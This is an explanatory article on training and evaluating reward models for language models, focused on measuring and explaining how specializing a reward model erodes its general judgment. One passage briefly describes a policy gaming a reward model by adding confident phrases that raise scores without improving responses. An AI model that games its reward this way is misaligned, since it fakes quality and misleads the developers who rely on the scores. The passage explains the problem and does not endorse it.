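# Keeping General Judgment Intact While Specializing Reward Models

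## How reward models are trained and how their judgment is tested

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people cannot read and grade every response produced during training. They collect a limited number of judgments from people (or from another AI), fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of further judgments. Some developers then fine-tune the reward model on the preferences of one field or one group of users. This usually makes it better at judging that field but can make it worse at judging everything else.

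*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), set the usual pattern. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers from hired labelers. The labelers then ranked four to nine responses per prompt for a set of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy toward higher scores. Reward models are also used after training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one to keep.

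### One number per response

The most common kind is the scalar reward model, and building one starts from an existing language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a hidden state: a long list of numbers that encodes the token in the light of everything before it. Normally a final layer turns hidden states into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a reward head, typically a single linear layer that turns a hidden state into one number. The prompt and the response go in together, and the score comes from the hidden state at the last token, where the network has the whole response behind it. The standard recipe throws away the outputs at all other positions, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. In symbols, with x for the prompt and y for the response:

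r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h is the last hidden state and u holds the weights of the reward head.

The head is tiny and starts from random values, so nearly everything a new reward model can do comes from the language model underneath. But training only the head works badly. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The reward model ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly when the language model was frozen, and 72.1% when training could change the language model too. Learning to judge well therefore seems to require changes to the network's internal representations, and later training can change them again.

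The training itself rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

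loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid converts this to a probability of 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

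Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences, and the same best policy under the usual RLHF objective, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reward model whose scores all drift upward during further training may still judge as well as before. Testing whether its judgment has changed requires looking at how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

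### Written verdicts and implicit rewards

A generative reward model, or judge model, keeps the language model's ability to write and produces its judgment as text. *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into generative and scalar models, and calls the scalar ones "discriminative". The simplest judge is an ordinary language model prompted with the user's question, two responses and a request for a verdict. Other judges are trained for the task. For example, in *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to list the differences between two responses, write a rubric from the differences that matter, check both responses against each criterion, and then name a winner. They used 50,000 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that the model got right only some of the time.

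Whether scalar or generative reward models judge better depends on the test and on which models are compared, so it is too early to dismiss the scalar design. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that generative models tend to trail on reward model benchmarks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also finds scalar models in most of the top places, though most of them reach only around 70% on mathematical reasoning, where generative models do better. Chen and colleagues report that *RightDiff* beats all open reward models on the average of two benchmarks, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open scalar model. On RM-Bench, one of the two benchmarks, *RightDiff* scores 76.1, while *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the best Skywork version at 92.8.

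A policy can also act as a reward model without a separate scoring component. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trained policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). This is the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen reference model, multiplied by a constant β. The full expression has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that implicit reward models tend to do worse than scalar ones when the wording of responses changes, for example through paraphrase or translation, but about as well or better when the subject changes.

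### From general to narrow preferences

A specialized reward model typically goes through three rounds of training, as described in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The first produces the base language model from large amounts of text. In the second, developers add a reward head and train the model on general preference pairs, which cover many kinds of prompts and criteria most people share, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the third, they continue training on narrow preference data from one domain, style, criterion or group of users.

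The case for the third round is that people want different things from the same question. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the most valuable movies. That person probably cares about acting and cinematography in a film seminar but box office in a business meeting, so no single ranking of answers suits both settings. Reward models can also specialize by skill instead of taste. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, works with separate generative judges for safety, mathematics and code.

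Specialized preference data is scarce because it has to come from a particular profession or person, and experts' time is expensive, whereas almost anyone can contribute a general preference. The model therefore learns what it can about good responses from plentiful data first, so that the scarce pairs only have to teach it what is special about the field. Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 200,000 general pairs for the second round. For the third, they used no experts. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four domains (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art), and for each domain they marked its own answer as better than the others. This makes the experiment clean, but the preferences are simulated, and they conflict by design because the answer preferred in one domain is rejected in the others. Cheng and colleagues also note that whoever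 specializes the model may not have access to the second round's general data for privacy reasons, which constrains any remedy.

A reward model gets its general judgment from both its base model and the preference data used to train it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models from different starting points and found that the base model's strengths carry over. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is good at mathematics, judged mathematics better than models ten times the size built on Llama 3.1. Among the preference datasets, one helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another with factual accuracy. For every base model, training on both gave a better average score than training on either alone. Specializing a reward model could therefore weaken abilities gained from either source.

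### Counting correct rankings

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, and random guessing gives 50%. For a judge model, the measure is the share of correct verdicts.

An accuracy of 70% may be close to the maximum, because labelers often disagree with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on their rankings predicted the preferences of labelers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside it with 69.6%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on older test sets at 60 to 70% for the same reason. It therefore uses mostly pairs where one response is better for a reason that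 people can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

The original RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four main groups. Chat (358 pairs) pairs good answers to open-ended questions with clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, and rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety (740) requires a model to prefer refusals to dangerous requests and real answers to innocent questions that contain an alarming word. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics and code with faulty versions. A fifth group, Prior Sets, collects older preference data and has half weight in the original overall score. Many later papers, including *RightDiff*, leave it out, so overall scores from different papers are not always comparable.

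A single model's scores can differ widely between groups. ArmoRM, the best open model in the first comparison, scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

By 2025 the leading models scored so high on this benchmark that Malik and colleagues made a harder one, RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and roughly 70% of them are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their comparison.

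| Domain | Prompts | What marks a correct response | Top model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the request warrants | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It stays on the question | 98.4 |
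| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

In five of the domains, the model scores one correct response and three wrong ones, and the correct one must score highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This test is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the correct response must win three comparisons at once. If a model got 90% of pairs right and its errors were independent, it would pass only 73% of these prompts. In the Ties domain, every valid answer should outscore every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should be larger than the spread among the valid ones.

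The final score is an unweighted average over the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Scores in the small domains are also noisy, and a model that gets half of the 160 instruction-following prompts right has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but a change of two or three points in one small domain is still weak evidence of a real difference.

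Other suites cover what these two miss. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. RM-Bench tests whether a model can still find the better answer when length and formatting favor the worse one. JudgeBench tests judgments of factual and logical correctness in difficult pairs, and PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. Accuracy on these benchmarks only partly predicts how good a policy trained with the reward model will be.

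A workable definition of "general judgment" is accuracy across many domains and criteria. Researchers measure it on either held-out general preference pairs or a broad benchmark, and they need to report domains separately because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. *VERA* (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge on data with no particular safety objective. The judge's accuracy on the Safety domain of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its average over all domains fell by less than two points. In a 14-billion-parameter judge, Safety accuracy fell by 24 points and the average rose slightly.

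## What counts as forgetting in a reward model, and how much has been measured

Forgetting is the accuracy on general preference data that a reward model loses while it specializes. Measuring it takes two versions of the same model, one saved before the narrow training and one saved after, and a single set of general test pairs for both:

forgetting = general accuracy before − general accuracy after

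A reward model that ranked 80% of general pairs correctly before specialization and 76% afterwards has forgotten 4 percentage points. Negative forgetting means that the narrow training improved general judgment. Forgetting should be reported alongside the specialization gain, which is accuracy on the narrow domain after training minus accuracy before. Otherwise, a model that learned nothing would show zero forgetting and look like a success.

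Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, apply the same subtraction to a language model's abilities instead of its judgment. They average its scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, code and similar skills, and subtract the average after preference training from the average before. They then look for training data that maximizes the gain minus the forgetting. This gives a point of gain and a point of forgetting equal weight, but a developer may weigh them differently. A hospital might accept losing five points of accuracy on poetry to gain two on clinical answers, but probably not losing five points on safety.

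Measuring forgetting requires comparing a specialized judge with the same model before its narrow training. A comparison with GPT-4 shows which model is better, but it cannot show what the judge lost, because the judge didn't start as GPT-4.

### Changes that are not forgetting

Poor transfer is the easiest problem to mistake for forgetting. Suppose a reward model specialized for law ranks only 55% of Swahili pairs correctly. If its accuracy was already 55% before the legal training, it had never learned to judge Swahili, so the low score isn't a result of forgetting.

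A fall in accuracy on a general test set can also be what the developer wanted. For example, a hospital might specialize a general reward model on the preferences of clinicians, who want terse answers. When a prompt asked for the usual adult dose of an antibiotic, general labelers preferred a response that gives the dose, explains what the drug does and warns about side effects, but clinicians prefer the dose on one line. After specialization the model scores the one-line answer higher. This counts as an error on the general test set, although the model has learned what the hospital meant to teach. If the model also starts to score a two-line bedtime story above a full one, or a short wrong proof above a longer correct one, that is forgetting, because the clinicians never expressed either preference.

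To separate forgetting from intended change, the hospital can ask clinicians to relabel the general test pairs in their field. Suppose 200 of the test's 2,000 pairs are medical, and the clinicians reverse the general label on 60 of them. If accuracy on the original labels falls by three points, the model makes 60 more errors. None of the fall is forgetting if the new errors are those same 60 pairs, but all of it is if they are spread over stories, code and safety.

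Some pairs can't be sorted this way. If a nurse and a parent type the same question about a dose but need different answers, a reward model that sees only the text will be wrong for one of them, however well it retains its general judgment. The developer would have to add information about the user to the prompt or keep two models.

A change in the scale of the scores is not forgetting either, since forgetting concerns only how the model ranks responses. Doubling every score, for instance, preserves the rankings but widens the gaps between scores. Wider gaps may affect the algorithm that trains a policy on those scores, which is a reason to recalibrate them.

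A policy can learn to exploit a reward model by finding responses that score well without being good, for example by adding confident phrases that raise their scores. This can happen even when the reward model is frozen, because the responses it receives change while its accuracy on a fixed test stays the same. Forgetting may give a policy more weaknesses to exploit, but measuring forgetting requires scoring the same responses with the reward model before and after specialization.

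### Separating a loss from noise

Measured accuracy depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the test set. With true accuracy p and n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 2,000 pairs at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.009, or about 0.9 percentage points. If a researcher tests the two versions of the model on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, about 1.3 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance.

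A better method is to give both versions the same n pairs and count where they disagree. Let b be the number of pairs whose ranking changed from correct to wrong after specialization, and c the number that changed from wrong to correct. Forgetting is then (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. If n is 2,000, b is 100 and c is 60, forgetting is 40/2,000, or two percentage points, and the standard error is √160/2,000, or 0.6 points. The same two-point fall is now more than three standard errors from zero, because the 1,840 pairs on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

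The count b is worth reporting separately because gains on other items can hide losses. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen-2-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The net fall was 6.5 points, but the model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. The same arithmetic applies to reward models, although Qwen was solving problems here rather than judging answers.

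These standard errors cover only the choice of test pairs. Retraining with another random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and one run per condition is not enough to estimate the difference.

### Judges outside their training conditions

Early warnings about narrow training came from judge models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four public judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters, each on test sets made for the others. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two responses, Prometheus grades one response at a time, and Auto-J can do both.

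JudgeLM reached 82.4% accuracy on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%, while Prometheus reached 24.6%. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus grade the two responses separately, as it was trained to do, and compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2%. About half of the gap between Prometheus and JudgeLM came from the format of the task. Not every judge did worse on another judge's test set. Auto-J scored 72.2% on PandaLM's test set, where PandaLM itself scored 69.0%.

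The judges also responded poorly to new instructions. Auto-J detected false statements in answers with 58.3% accuracy when the prompt named this criterion and 59.6% with its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to give an explanation before the verdict, both models kept to their usual output format. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into single-task classifiers. As evidence, they trained a classifier about one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge on JudgeLM's data, and it reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set.

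However, they compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not run the judges' starting models on the same tests. The cross-tests therefore show that the judges transfer poorly, but not how much they forgot. The best hint of a real loss is JudgeLM's failure to explain first when asked, because it started from Vicuna, a chat model that should have been able to do so.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, came closer to a before-and-after test. They studied how long a judge stays useful as the models it evaluates improve. They collected right and wrong answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from an older, weaker group of language models and a newer, stronger one. They then trained judges of 8 and 24 billion parameters on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both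 orders of presentation, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

Judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones. Mistral-24B, trained with DPO, scored 68.6% on older responses and 65.4% on newer ones, both on questions absent from its training data. Before any judge training, it had scored 40.8% and 38.0%, so most of the gap is probably due to the newer pairs being harder. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because the judge did not change between the two measurements.

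Whether a judge had seen the question in training made a larger difference. The same Mistral judge scored 76.6% on fresh responses to questions from its training set, eight points more than on unseen questions, while the untrained model scored about the same on both. If the general test set shares prompts with the general training data, accuracy before specialization is therefore higher than it would be on unseen questions. Later training could remove this advantage, and the drop would look like forgetting even if the model judged new questions as well as before.

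One of the experiments does measure forgetting. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on older responses, trained them further on newer ones, and tested them on both. They tried two values of the DPO constant β, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. The scores below are percentages on unseen questions.

| Judge | Older responses: before | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 1 | Newer responses: before | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 1 |
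|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 68.6 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 |

With 2,500 test pairs, Mistral-24B's four-point drop at β = 0.1 is the only loss on older responses that is clearly larger than the noise. Even that drop is hard to attribute to specialization, because the judge also lost three points on newer responses, the kind it was trained on. On questions from the training set, its accuracy on newer responses rose from 72.2% to 73.8%. That looks more like overfitting to familiar questions than losing old skills while gaining new ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved on newer responses and lost nothing on older ones.

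### Reasoning judges trained on mathematics, code and safety

Old and new answers to mathematics problems call for much the same skill, so large losses between them would be surprising. Mathematics and safety have less in common. *RM-OPD*, which mainly concerns combining specialists into one judge, includes a small experiment on these domains. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, and trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. The accuracies on RewardBench, in percent, are:

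| Training data | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Math | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Math and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Math, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

In the original table, the last three rows, labeled "+Math", "+Code" and "+Safety", are separately trained models, each with one more domain in its pool of training data. The bottom row matches the results given elsewhere in the paper for a model trained on all three domains together. Because the table prints each drop relative to the row above, a reader could easily mistake the rows for successive stages in training one model. The fall in mathematics from 96.4% to 92.6% may well show that the domains interfere with one another when they share a model, but it is a difference between models and doesn't show that one model learned mathematics and then forgot it.

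Only the step from no training to training on mathematics alone is a clean before-and-after comparison. Safety accuracy fell by 3.0 points on a test of 740 pairs, which is little more than one standard error when estimated without per-pair results. The drop in the average over four safety benchmarks, from 59.9% to 56.3%, is more convincing because it is roughly three standard errors. Over the same training, the average over four code benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 68.6%, although the training data had no code domain.

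Variation between training runs may account for some of this. *RM-OPD* also reports a separate mathematics specialist, which averaged 86.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the mathematics-only model in this experiment. This three-point difference between two models trained only on mathematics is almost as large as the measured loss in safety.

### Two preferences trained in sequence

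The most complete measurements come from policies trained with DPO. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another, and tested it on both after each stage. They used four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF each supplied preferences for helpful and for harmless answers, HelpSteer2 for verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback for instruction following and honesty. Each stage was one pass over at most 9,000 preference pairs. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to the frozen weights and amount to about 1% of the model's parameters.

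Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which training has moved the policy toward the preferred response, relative to the original model. This is the pairwise accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, with the original model as the reference. It is 50% before training by construction, and a value below 50% means training has moved the policy against those preferences on most pairs. Every figure in the table below is accuracy on the objective trained first. The last column shows accuracy on that objective for a model trained only on the other one.

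| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) | Other objective alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 41.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 38.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 45.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 73.5 |
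| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 |

Accuracy on the first objective fell in five of the eight cases, by 5.6 to 10.7 points. Each fall is more than 2.5 standard errors, even without comparing results pair by pair. The small rises on UltraFeedback, which has about 700 test pairs, could be due to chance. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

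All of the losses were partial. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness kept about two-thirds of its 17-point gain from the first stage, while helpfulness kept only a third of its 16-point gain, so the order of training mattered even with the same two datasets. Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with opposite labels in the two training sets, and less than 1% of the prompts overlapped, so contradictory labels are not an obvious explanation. The two criteria could still clash on similar prompts, for example if one set rewards answering a risky question and the other rewards refusing a similar one. The losses occurred even though the gradients of the two objectives hardly opposed each other.

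Average score gaps are a poor substitute for ranking accuracy. On helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy fell by ten points while the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23. A few very large gaps can cause this. For example, if four pairs have gaps of 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, the average is 0.63 and three pairs are ranked correctly. If further training changes the gaps to 6, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.5, the average rises to 1.23 but only one pair is ranked correctly.

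Bhandari and colleagues also examined which pairs had changed. For each test pair, they measured the margin by which the policy favored the preferred response after the first stage, using the average log-probability per token. They divided the pairs into quarters by this margin, then computed how much it changed in the second stage.

- When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the helpful pairs with the widest margins lost the most, 0.093 on average. The two middle quarters lost 0.044 and 0.030, and the quarter with the narrowest margins lost nothing.
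- In the reverse order, the harmless pairs in the two lower quarters lost about 0.025 each, and the upper two hardly moved.
- Harmless pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF gained in every quarter, from 0.032 at the bottom to 0.151 at the top.
- On UltraFeedback, the top quarter gained 0.81 for instruction following and 1.03 for honesty, several times the gains in the lower quarters.

So second-stage training can weaken or strengthen the judgments a model made with the widest margins. The effect on rankings is less clear, because a loss that would reverse a close pair can leave a wide-margin pair correctly ranked. In three of the five cases where accuracy fell, the average per-token margin even rose slightly. The quarters help locate the changes, but measuring the effect on rankings still requires counting which ones flipped.

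A preference seems to survive when the new data also supports it, and to weaken when the new data is neutral toward it or conflicts with it. The evidence is in the last column of the table. In the three cases where the first preference survived, training on the second objective alone raised accuracy on the first to at least 73.5%. In the five where it weakened, training on the second objective alone left accuracy on the first at or below 51.4%.

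Bhandari and colleagues give more weight to signal strength in explaining why harmlessness survived in PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of the dataset's harmless pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe response, and the average reward gap after the first stage was about 15 times the one in HH-RLHF. But most of the preferred responses in its helpful data are also benign, so training on them teaches harmlessness as well. The experiment does not show whether the preference lasted because it was strong or because later training kept reinforcing it. Testing this would require training a strong safety preference first, then training on helpfulness data that is neutral on safety.

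The mathematics-trained judge in *RM-OPD* fits the same pattern. It became better at judging code, which also requires careful checking of correctness, and somewhat worse at judging safety. Eight orderings and one judge are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest looking for damage first in domains that the narrow data does not also teach. Damage there can be much greater than ten points; in *VERA*, safety accuracy fell by 31 points. All these measurements come from written judges or DPO policies, but Cheng and colleagues tested scalar reward models directly.

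## Why narrow preference training changes judgments elsewhere

A reward model judges every domain with the same parameters, so training that improves its judgments of legal letters can also change its judgments of poems or code. The damage has four main explanations. Narrow training may distort features that the base model learned, directly oppose the general objective, teach a shortcut that fails in other domains, or leave an old ability intact inside the network but stop it from affecting the score. More than one can happen in the same training run.

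### Distorted features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a developer puts a new head on a pretrained network and trains both together. A common summary is that the random head makes large errors at first, which send large gradients into the pretrained layers. Their argument goes further than that. They analyzed a simple network that multiplies an input x by a matrix B to get features, and multiplies the features by a head v to get an output. With squared error, the gradient for B on one training example is

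2 × (output − target) × v xᵀ

Each update therefore changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so the features of inputs that point in other directions stay the same. But the head adapts to the altered features, and the network uses the same head for every input.

Suppose the right output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0, so it only needs to learn v = 1. But x₂ is 0 in all the training data, so training finishes when v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, both numbers rise, ending at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Since b₂ is still 1, the network now multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. It fits the training data exactly but has a 21% error on any input where only x₂ is nonzero. A head that starts at zero sends no gradient into the features at the first step, so large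 early gradients don't cause this error.

The remedy is to train the head alone until it fits, which is called linear probing, and only then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v reaches 1 while b₁ and b₂ stay put, and there is nothing left to correct. Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Images like the training data (%) | Shifted images (%) |
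|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On one set of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference was in the predicted direction but small, so the features of unfamiliar inputs do move in a deep network, although they stay fixed in the linear model. Training the head first reduced both averages to about 0.001.

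Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. With 8,000 training pairs, a model with frozen features scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness unlike the training data, and a fully trained one scored 65.1%. The two were level on MT-Bench, another outside test. With 40,000 pairs the fully trained model was ahead on both tests, and with 400,000 it led by seven points on HHH-Alignment. This is weak evidence for distortion. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so the frozen model's 3.7-point lead is within about one standard error. The experiment also measures transfer rather than forgetting, because the starting model was not already a reward model.

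Specialization usually starts from a general reward model that already has a trained head, unlike the setting where Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a random head distorts pretrained features. Keeping the trained head is similar to their remedy of training the head before fine-tuning the whole model, but replacing it with a random one brings the problem back. Even a trained head has to change if the narrow preferences differ from the general ones, and that change affects every domain.

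Other evidence from scalar reward models is indirect. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained these models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Accuracy on the other datasets often improved when a penalty kept the models' hidden states near their starting values. This would be expected if distorting the hidden states did harm, but the datasets also differed in prompts, response styles and labeling rules, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause.

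### Interfering gradients

Call the loss on general pairs L_G and its gradient g_G, and the loss on narrow pairs L_N and its gradient g_N. One training step on narrow data, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − η g_N. To first order, the general loss becomes

L_G(θ − η g_N) ≈ L_G(θ) − η (g_G · g_N)

To first order, the change in general loss is therefore −η times the inner product of the two gradients. Narrow training lowers the general loss when the gradients point in similar directions (a positive inner product), raises it when they point in opposing directions, and leaves it unchanged when they are at right angles.

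*RM-OPD* uses a version of this formula to explain why its judge models improved in some domains and got worse in others, but its evidence is the pattern of accuracies. Bhandari and colleagues measured the gradients directly in their DPO policies. Five to eight times during each second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch of examples. Across the eight orderings, the average cosine between the two ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, which means the gradients were nearly perpendicular, at angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees. Accuracy on the first objective still fell in five of the eight orderings, including a ten-point drop in the run with the highest cosine, where the gradients agreed slightly.

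This counts against direct opposition as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. The measurements cover only the low-rank adapters, and Bhandari and colleagues call them suggestive rather than causal. Noise could also hide a conflict. A gradient computed on a small batch is mostly noise, which is unrelated between batches. If the consistent part makes up a tenth of each gradient's length, a true cosine of −0.7 would show up as −0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.007.

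Bhandari and colleagues also compared the adapters before and after the second stage. The adapters changed by 4.5 to 16.1% of their length, in a direction almost exactly at right angles to the earlier adapters, which suggests that the second stage did not undo the first. But the adapters' lengths make this weak evidence.

After the first stage, the adapters had a length between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs. The usual random starting values would give adapters of this size a length of about 48.9 before any training, so a comparison with that length is mostly a comparison with random numbers and reveals little about what the first stage taught. The distance the adapters moved also didn't predict loss of accuracy. They moved furthest on UltraFeedback, where accuracy held up, and least on HelpSteer2, where it fell in both training orders.

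Forgetting can also occur without any first-order conflict. A reward model that has finished its general training sits near a minimum of the general loss, where g_G is close to zero and the formula above predicts almost no change. The change then depends mainly on curvature. If narrow training moves the parameters by a total of d, the general loss rises by about ½ dᵀH d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the general loss. A step along a high-curvature direction therefore raises the general loss much more than an equally long step along a flat one, even though the slope at the starting point is near zero in both directions.

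### Shortcuts that work only in the narrow domain

Suppose a law firm specializes a reward model on pairs of letters. Both letters in each pair are equally correct, and the lawyers prefer the more formal one. Reduce the model to two features:

reward = correctness + w × formality

At the start of training, w is 0. The two letters in each of the firm's pairs are equally correct, so training can lower the loss only by raising w. Now suppose a general pair contains a friendly, accurate explanation and a stiff, wrong one, and the accurate one scores 1 higher in correctness but 2 lower in formality. The accurate explanation's margin is 1 − 2w, so the ranking flips once w exceeds 0.5. Ordinary training would raise w well past 0.5. If the firm's letters differ by 1 in formality, w = 0.5 gives the preferred letter a probability of only 62%, and reaching 90% takes w = 2.2.

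The model learned that formality is good, without unlearning anything about correctness. The firm's data fits that rule as well as it fits the narrower rule that formality is good in legal letters.

In the same example, accuracy can fall even when the gradients start at right angles. Suppose the correct answer is more formal by 2 in half of the general pairs and less formal by 2 in the other half. At w = 0, the first half pushes w up and the second half pushes it down equally, so the general gradient has no component along w. The narrow gradient lies entirely along w, so the inner product of the two gradients is zero. Yet once w passes 0.5, general accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

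This only partly reconciles the two findings. As w rises, the pairs close to flipping produce larger gradients, and the gradients come to oppose each other, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found average cosines near zero over the whole second stage. In a network with millions of trainable parameters, the direction corresponding to w might be too small a part of each gradient to noticeably affect the cosine, but they did not test this.

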